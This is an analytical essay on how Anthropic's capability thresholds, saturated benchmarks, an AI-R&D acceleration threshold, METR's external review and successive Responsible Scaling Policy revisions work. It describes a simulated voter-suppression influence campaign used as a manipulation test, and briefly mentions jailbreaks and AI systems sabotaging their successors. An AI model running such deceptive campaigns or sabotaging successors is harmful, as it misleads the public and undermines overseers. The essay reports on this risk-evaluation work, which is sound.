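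The threshold had also changed. In early February, Anthropic was trying to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Under the policy it applied in September, the corresponding condition was that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic could rule this out more easily partly because it was much harder for models to meet. CoBench also had no bearing on the policy's other condition, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic declared the threshold met in November because of that condition.

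### A manipulation test that saturated in two months

Anthropic's safety framework also has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

To test for this, Anthropic gives a model simulated social media platforms and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to deepen social divisions. The platforms ban accounts and limit posting, so the model has to adapt. Anthropic uses a version of the model trained less to refuse harmful requests, and reports the median score, out of 32, from eight attempts at the hardest level.

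| Model | Voter suppression | Social division |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic introduced this version of the test with Opus 5 in July 2026. By September, Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with Tier 2, and Anthropic judged that the test appeared saturated. It called the result inconclusive because the score was at or near the maximum the simulation could measure, and because Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knew whether real people would have trusted the model or changed their minds.

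Both points are correct, but the second was true before the test began. No score could have shown that the model manipulates real people, so the test could only rule out Tier 2. Once a model scored too high to rule it out, Anthropic had lost its evidence of safety and needed a plan. It said it would keep improving its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test, and noted that the fully trained model refused the tasks.

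A developer that calls a test result inconclusive still has to choose which safeguards to apply. Anthropic's approach to biological risk is a better example to follow. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, but gave the model stronger safeguards than it had given less capable models. A developer could adopt the same rule for every saturated test: if the score no longer rules out the next tier, that tier's safeguards apply until a better test rules it out.

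### Harder and longer tests

The obvious remedy is to write harder questions, which is fairly cheap, but the new test may not last long. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, although the second figure was for SWE-bench Verified, a subset on which models scored higher. In 2026, Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no difference. It prevents models from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at the task. Tests written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of paid workers. ExploitBench, a hacking test published in May 2026, was essentially saturated by November, according to thezvi.

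Harder questions can also make scores less reliable. BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of biological data analysis, includes problems that human experts could not solve. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview attempted each problem five times. On problems that people could solve, it usually succeeded every time or never. When it solved a harder one, it typically did so in only one or two attempts. The score depends heavily on how many attempts evaluators allow, so they have to run each problem repeatedly and fix the number of attempts in advance.

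Sometimes a developer can get more information from an old test by scoring it differently. In the RNA test, Anthropic used to report each model's single best design and its accuracy across all sequences. It found that recent models differed more clearly in the quality of their typical design and in their accuracy on the best 5% of sequences. If a developer has kept the original answers, it can rescore them with almost no extra work and apply the new measure to earlier models too. But rescoring helps only if the model still makes mistakes that the old score missed.

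Longer tasks leave more room for failure and are more like real work. They are expensive to create because someone has to measure how well people do them, and having three experts each spend a month on one task costs three months' pay. Few of them exist, which limits how precisely they can measure a model's success rate. If a model fails all of ten such tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%.

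Even benchmarks of month-long tasks can saturate. Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of academic work. The tasks that are easiest to score automatically may also be the ones models do best. METR, which had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1, found the model especially strong on tasks with clear, frequent feedback, but still below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. METR suspects that much real research depends on such judgement, so a benchmark of only automatically scored tasks would exaggerate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

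### Limit evaluations

A limit evaluation might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as hard as making a biological weapon. A model that passes very probably has the dangerous capability, so this kind of test avoids much of the asymmetry. Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations partly as a backstop in case AI advanced too quickly for cheaper tests. He also wanted them to give designers of cheaper tests a target, since a model that would fail the limit evaluation should also fail a good cheap test.

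The main difficulties with running a trial are the time and people it requires. A trial needs a laboratory, amateurs, supervisors and a comparison group without AI, and could easily take three months. Anthropic released new leading models in April, June, July, September and November 2026, so a trial of one model would often finish after the next had come out.

A developer could still use the result of a limit evaluation to judge later models. If one model fails the evaluation, and its successor does no better on cheaper tests that aren't saturated, the successor would probably fail too. The developer would need to repeat the limit evaluation only after a clear improvement on the cheaper tests. This makes limit evaluations affordable for a few of the most serious dangers, but hardly for every danger on a long list.

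### Linking an old test to a new one

A new test normally has no baseline. Linking provides one by putting old and new scores on a single scale. The simplest method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. If the formula from item response theory holds, equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds, even near the ceiling.

Suppose a developer has a biology test that is about to saturate, and a harder replacement. It proceeds as follows:

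1. Give both tests to several models that are near neither the top nor the bottom of either one.
2. Convert the scores to log-odds.
3. Subtract each model's new figure from its old one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to any later model's log-odds on the new test to place it on the old scale.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
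| A | 50% | 12% | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The new test is two log-odds units harder than the old one. Model D scores 97% on the old test and 82% on the new one, and model E scores 99% and 95%. They are only two points apart on the old test, but their log-odds on the new test are 1.5 and 2.9, or 3.5 and 4.9 on the old scale. That gap is larger than the gap between A and B, even though A and B scored 23 points apart on the old test.

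The developer can also convert its pass mark to the new test. If it accepted models that scored below 50% on the old test, the equivalent mark on the new one is 12%. If it kept the mark at 50%, it would accept a model as capable as C, which scored 88% on the old test.

Real differences rarely agree exactly. If they were 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, the equivalent pass mark could be anywhere from 7% to 20%, and the cautious choice would be 7%. A wide spread may also mean that the tests measure different skills. Knowing facts about viruses and planning an experiment are both part of biology, but a model can improve at one without the other.

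Linking the old test to its replacement requires little beyond running older models again, but the developer has to do it in time. If the developer waits until every available model scores 97% on the old test, small errors and faulty questions will outweigh the differences in ability. The best time to introduce a replacement is when leading models score perhaps 70% or 80% on the existing test.

When there are many tests, statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes Epoch AI's public index as a combination of 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI has also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that scale, compared with about five months on Anthropic's general index. A scale for one subject is more useful for a threshold in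 that subject, but it is less certain because it uses fewer tests.

Linking restores the trend and the distance between models. It can show how far a model is from being dangerous only if one point on the scale comes from something like a limit evaluation.

### Measuring real work

Real work has no maximum score, so measures of it don't saturate. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implied about research. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before and that code had not become wordier. All the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

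The first assumption is especially doubtful. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times the code represents only four times the work. Researchers also spend time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and more code may not help much with either. Anthropic could check the first assumption by having engineers compare samples of old and new code without knowing which is which.

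Real-world measures also depend on information that companies prefer to keep secret. Anthropic removed many of its indicators of research speed from the public version of its August report, so outsiders can't check them. The results arrive late because a model has to be in use before anyone can measure its effect, and Anthropic admits that it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

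## A threshold defined by the past rate of progress

Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon, but one of Anthropic's describes how fast its models are improving. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if the rate of AI progress doubles compared with the past, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Applying this threshold requires a baseline of past progress, so what people can tolerate is not defined separately from what they have seen before, as it usually is.

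The limit is still meant to prevent harm. Anthropic fears that automated AI research could improve models so fast that new dangers in weapons, robotics and other fields arrive almost together, with little time to build safeguards between them. But it didn't base the factor of two on how fast anyone can build safeguards. If safety teams can keep up with only 1.5 times the old pace, they will fall behind well before progress reaches the threshold. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder requirements.

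A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, at no more than five times their cost, would also meet the threshold. CoBench tests for that ability, which is a separate problem from measuring the pace of progress.

### Why 81 and not 18

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old rate. In its example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one:

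acceleration = log(new yearly factor) / log(old yearly factor)

For an 81-fold increase the answer is 2, and for an 18-fold increase it is only 1.3.

AI can improve algorithms much sooner than it can build data centres. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold a year for their combined growth to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old rate.

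Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not double the rate of progress. Suppose the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Doubling their productivity would then make algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast. Computing power supplies the other half of overall progress and wouldn't speed up, so overall progress would be only 1.21 times as fast. To double the overall rate, researchers would have to become nine times as productive.

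Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output could therefore be correct even if progress was well short of the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says the eightfold rise in code behind that estimate almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Evaluators mostly measure the pace in points a year on Anthropic's index, the AECI. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year, as in Anthropic's April trend line, the trigger is about 27 points a year. Measuring the pace this way assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point further down. If the same amount of progress earns more points near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration.

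### Two baselines

To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If the expected rate were 12 points a year and the fastest past rate were 15, the threshold would be 30 points a year.

Requiring three generations prevents one lucky release from raising the threshold. Excluding periods of heavy AI help also keeps the new, faster progress out of the baseline, so the threshold can't creep upwards as NASA's tolerance for foam loss did.

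The comparison with past progress matters most when research is getting harder. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 without AI, but AI keeps it at 14. AI has doubled the rate, yet the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic changed the wording in July to make clear that this wouldn't meet the threshold. It argued that the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, whereas the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

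That is a fair choice for a limit on speed. But AI systems that supply half of a company's progress have plenty of opportunity to sabotage their successors, however fast the company is progressing overall. Anthropic has to rely on its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings to address that risk.

### What Anthropic has to believe

Anthropic must expect a doubling but doesn't have to wait until it has observed one. It must also think that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, it must think that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

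Plausibility is a low but sensible standard for a claim about causes, because establishing the cause could take longer than anyone can safely wait. Anthropic gives no standard for the doubling itself, so two people could agree that there is a 40% chance that progress has doubled and still disagree about whether the threshold is met.

### From "less than 2" to 1.97

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

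METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version and published its review on 5 November. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with that, but readers of the public report could not have known whether the figure was 1.5% or 30% below the trigger. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

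METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A figure of 1.97 can't explain why they leaned that way, because with any realistic error, the true value would be above 2 almost as often as below it.

The choice of baseline might change the measured acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 had causes other than AI, though it thought AI had since helped sustain the faster pace. If the faster pace lasted three generations before AI contributed much, it belongs in the baseline. For example, if that speedup had raised the rate to 1.3 times its earlier level, a rate 1.97 times the earlier level would be only about 1.5 times the fastest rate without AI.

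### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes METR's account of the access Anthropic gave it. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

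The main result was that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This was well above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast for the year. In a summary reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase a great deal.

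METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

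The index also covers mostly tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. METR said there could also be an error in the other direction, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

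Outsiders can check little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and state which of them depended on missing evidence. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to hide research methods but a weaker one to hide a forecast of a total score, since a rival would learn very little from it about how to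 achieve that score.

METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. A bigger limitation of the study is probably its reliance on Anthropic to supply and explain the data. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else about measuring this acceleration. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence, and METR's team disagreed about it.

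### Models that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October.

Someone with only the public scores could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old slope. Thezvi thinks the internal models rule this out. If so, outsiders relying on the public scores would have misjudged the kind of change as well as its size, and more careful statistics could not have revealed the error.

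An unreleased model also has no release date, so an analyst might date it by the end of its training while dating older models by their release. If training ends two months before release, twelve months of progress would appear to have taken ten, and a constant rate would look 20% faster. Dating every model by the end of training avoids this error, but only the developer knows those dates.

### Had Anthropic crossed it?

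Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Her conclusion doesn't directly contradict the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging the situation as of 15 July and the study described October. At the new pace, three months bring as much progress as six used to.

The evidence for October was still mixed:

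| Condition | Evidence that Anthropic met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Double the fastest sustained rate without much AI help | METR's overall judgement was about twice the earlier rate. | The index gave 1.9, and METR compared it with the earlier period as a whole, not with its fastest stretch. |
| Double the rate expected without AI | METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. | Other causes would have sped up progress somewhat anyway. |
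| Automation plausibly a substantial cause | METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. | Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. |
| More acceleration likely | METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months. | Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. |

The 95% interval extends well below and well above the trigger. If it is read as a spread of plausible values, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 is roughly 40%. More precise measurement won't easily settle whether it was. The old rate was 13.6 points a year, so the difference between 1.9 and 2.0 times that rate is only 1.4 points after a full year, while Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was nearly 11 points wide.

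The ratio is as sensitive to the old rate as to the new one. If the old rate was 5% lower than METR estimated, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.0, and if it was 10% higher, the ratio falls to 1.7. METR suspected that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. After Mythos Preview, Todd had raised the similar possibility that Anthropic was simply catching up with other developers.

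METR's baseline also mixes two kinds of model, because it includes the months when developers first introduced reasoning models, which Epoch AI found to improve faster than others on most of its measures. A baseline restricted to reasoning models would probably have a steeper slope and leave less acceleration to explain. But it would cover a shorter time, so the slope would be less certain.

METR's estimate for AI's share creates another difficulty. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then 20% would have happened without it. Setting the old rate at 1:

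rate expected without AI = 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18
actual rate / rate expected without AI = 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6

On a strict reading, Anthropic's condition requires this last figure to be at least 2. With AI's share at 80%, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate. METR's central estimates put total progress at close to double the old rate, which is clearly below the threshold on this reading. On a looser reading, the expected rate is a continuation of the old trend, and the same estimates put Anthropic at the threshold. The looser reading fits better with the requirement that AI be only a plausible, substantial cause, because a company that had already shown that AI doubled its progress would have little need to ask whether AI's role was plausible.

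The exact answer matters less for deciding on safeguards. When the possible harm is 20 times as bad as a needless precaution, even a 5% chance justifies acting, so a 40% chance is ample reason to start adding the stronger safeguards.

### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision in a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to potential investors. Zinner compared the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. The amended prospectus also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

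On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than anything it had observed in current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and added that it was still assessing the data and their implications.

A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also said the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress. But only a series of models can double a rate of progress, so a system card is an awkward place to judge whether that has happened.

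The mismatch could affect whether Anthropic's risk reports need a full outside review. Anthropic must obtain one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it isn't obvious that any report on those models needs the review.

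The case for acting on expectations is strong. If progress doubles from 13.6 points a year, models' scores will rise above the old trend line by about 1.1 points a month. The interval for Mythos 5 extended about four points either side of its score, so it would take three to four months for a single model to be clearly above the line. Distinguishing a doubled rate from one 1.5 times the old rate would take about seven months. Testing several models on the same benchmarks would shorten the wait, but researchers make the improvements behind each model months before anyone can test it. A developer that waited for the scores to show a clear doubling would therefore be choosing safeguards for models when it already had more capable ones.

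However, outsiders can't examine a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. With Anthropic's permission, METR could compare those forecasts with the results once the model exists and report only the size of the error. This would show whether the forecasts deserve any trust without revealing how Anthropic builds its models.

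### After the determination

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to run ambitious projects at this threshold to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work so that AI systems can search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It will carry out systematic alignment assessments and try to make its own staff better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws.

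The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

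On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the delay runs until January, when Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said that no known or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He had already moved dozens of employees to work on security, safeguards and alignment, and said that more than 100 others would follow.

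These steps resemble the company's plans for the threshold and came less than three weeks after the determination, but that doesn't show that the determination led to them. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since 12 September, two months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

Outside scrutiny had also increased on 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* links this to concerns that AI companies had too much influence over independent reviews. The six can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the acceleration study, though it could give a later study better access and fewer deletions.

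McCandlish promised on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stood under the policy. When Zinner checked a week later, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report. The policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027.

The training delay will make the next measurement harder to interpret. At 27 points a year, six weeks of progress comes to about three points on the index. If the next model arrives six weeks late with the score Anthropic originally expected, it will be about three points below the faster trend, although AI's contribution to the research hasn't changed. Anyone calculating the new slope should therefore subtract the delay before deciding whether progress has slowed.

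## Fixing thresholds in advance and revising them later

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It twice reworded the threshold for a doubled rate of progress between April and July 2026, and it has changed several other thresholds. People disagree about whether a developer should fix its thresholds in advance and leave them alone or correct them as it learns.

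### The argument for fixed thresholds

1. A threshold matters most when obeying it is expensive, for example because the developer would have to hold back a model.
2. By then the developer has seen the result and has commercial reasons to move the line.
3. A developer that can move the line will do so once obeying it costs too much.
4. A threshold therefore protects people only if the developer can't change it after seeing the result.

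One reply to the first premise is that a threshold is also useful before any model reaches it. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He thinks the company became much better at stopping jailbreaks because making this a public goal in its policy got many busy departments to cooperate. He thinks people worked towards it mainly to avoid friction and embarrassment, not because the company might have to stop training models. But many people took the policy to be binding at the time, so the example can't show that a looser one would have worked as well.

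The second premise is hard to deny, but fixing the threshold doesn't remove the motive, and developers can still act on it by changing how they measure. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing the higher thresholds would have required a pause, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If the limit is 50% and a model scores 52%, a developer can pass the model without changing the limit by deciding that a few questions were faulty. A fixed threshold therefore needs a fixed test as well, but AI tests quickly stop being useful.

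As for the third premise, a developer may be able to change a rule and still find it difficult. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He says "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe the situation. But Anthropic then made four more revisions in less than five months, so the difficulty seems to depend on the size of the change and how many colleagues object.

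### The argument for revisable thresholds

1. Developers set early thresholds with little knowledge of how models would develop or which abilities would lead to harm.
2. They learn more as models improve.
3. Keeping a threshold that is known to be wrong is dangerous if it is too loose and wasteful if it is too tight.
4. Developers should therefore revise thresholds as they learn.

Ignorance can also be a reason to set a wide margin. An engineer who doesn't know how strong a bridge is will post a low weight limit, and can raise it after an inspection. This works only if people can work within the low limit in the meantime. NASA managers stopped enforcing a ban on falling foam when nothing could meet it.

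A developer that revises a threshold after seeing results knows how its own model scored and what it would lose by following the original rule. The written justification for a revision may look the same whether the developer's reasons are honest or self-serving. A useful test is whether the developer would have made the same change if the model had scored differently.

Under the third premise, the two errors count equally. But when the possible harm is far worse than a needless restriction, loosening a limit needs much more evidence than tightening it. Karnofsky replies that wasted effort can also reduce safety. He worries that the policy drew Anthropic's security staff towards protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and away from many duller improvements. That is a fair point when skilled staff are scarce, but it needs some evidence that the other work would have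 reduced risk more.

Both arguments allow tightening a threshold at any time and correcting one before anybody has relevant results. The dispute is about loosening a threshold when a model is already close to it.

### 2024: a buffer nobody could measure

Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. It also set a sixfold buffer, so a model was supposed to pass only if it would still lack the dangerous ability after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The next test would take place before that point.

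In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. No available technique could predict the buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on rough predictions. The company had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, although the policy arguably required a formal change first. Some tests did not use basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round finished three days late.

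Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, which calls for closer testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't need those safeguards.

The buffer is good evidence that early thresholds are based on poor knowledge. Six was a precise figure for something nobody could measure, and keeping it would have protected no one. The autonomy tasks are a harder case, because Anthropic changed its practice before it changed its rule. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant concluded that the company hadn't clearly changed its policy, but had either used a bad warning test or come to regard the tasks as very easy. Anthropic may have been right to regard them as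 very easy, but it reached that view while its models were getting better at such tasks.

### 2025: one research threshold becomes two

The 2024 policy had a single threshold for AI research. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that a model could meet this threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, with separate safeguards.

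The split made sense, since replacing a junior researcher is far less dangerous than transforming the field. It also reduced what Anthropic had to do when a model crossed the first threshold. Anthropic had previously said that the combined threshold might require security at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) or higher, where each ASL is a numbered set of safeguards. After the split, AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written argument about the risks of misalignment.

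In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to allow this, so the few employees able to steal the model added little risk. This is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had said it six months earlier. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, accused the company of changing an early commitment. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment,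 since it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution without deciding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned most of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow on its own.

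Anthropic gave several reasons for changing the policy. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve this, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the commitment by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it chose to change the policy openly before it reached those levels.

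Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe three options: pause when the policy requires it, keep the commitment but use its escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last, although their first reaction to the rewrite was negative. They note that in 2023 the escape clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but from October 2024 it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment had been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, but many people still believed it was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

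The timing supports both sides. As Anthropic said, it acted before it had to pause. But only two weeks earlier it had admitted that it could hardly rule out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the rewrite removed that threshold. The new policy had a threshold for sabotage that was similar in spirit, and Anthropic believes several of its past models would meet it. At that threshold, the company promises only to describe the models, its monitoring and the risk in its reports. More models therefore meet a threshold now, but the consequences are weaker. Karnofsky would count this as progress, because staff find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous when the admission doesn't stop the company.

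Another change soon looked mistaken. Version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch, without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 left them out. Less than two months later, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. A revision can rest on poor knowledge just as an original threshold can. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, but no threshold or other commitment required it to.

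The rewrite relied on published risk reports to make up for the lost commitment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company soon missed the deadline for one of these, an analysis that version 3.0 called for within 30 days of some internal deployments. Anthropic revised this rule in May. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. It can therefore delay the deadline by taking longer to decide.

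### New wording two weeks before Mythos 5

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording came from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the company printed both versions side by side in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. On 9 June it published its judgement that Mythos 5 did not reach the new threshold.

| | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
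|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Little, since the old team was only an example |
| How much help | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Enough to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use | Harder to cross |
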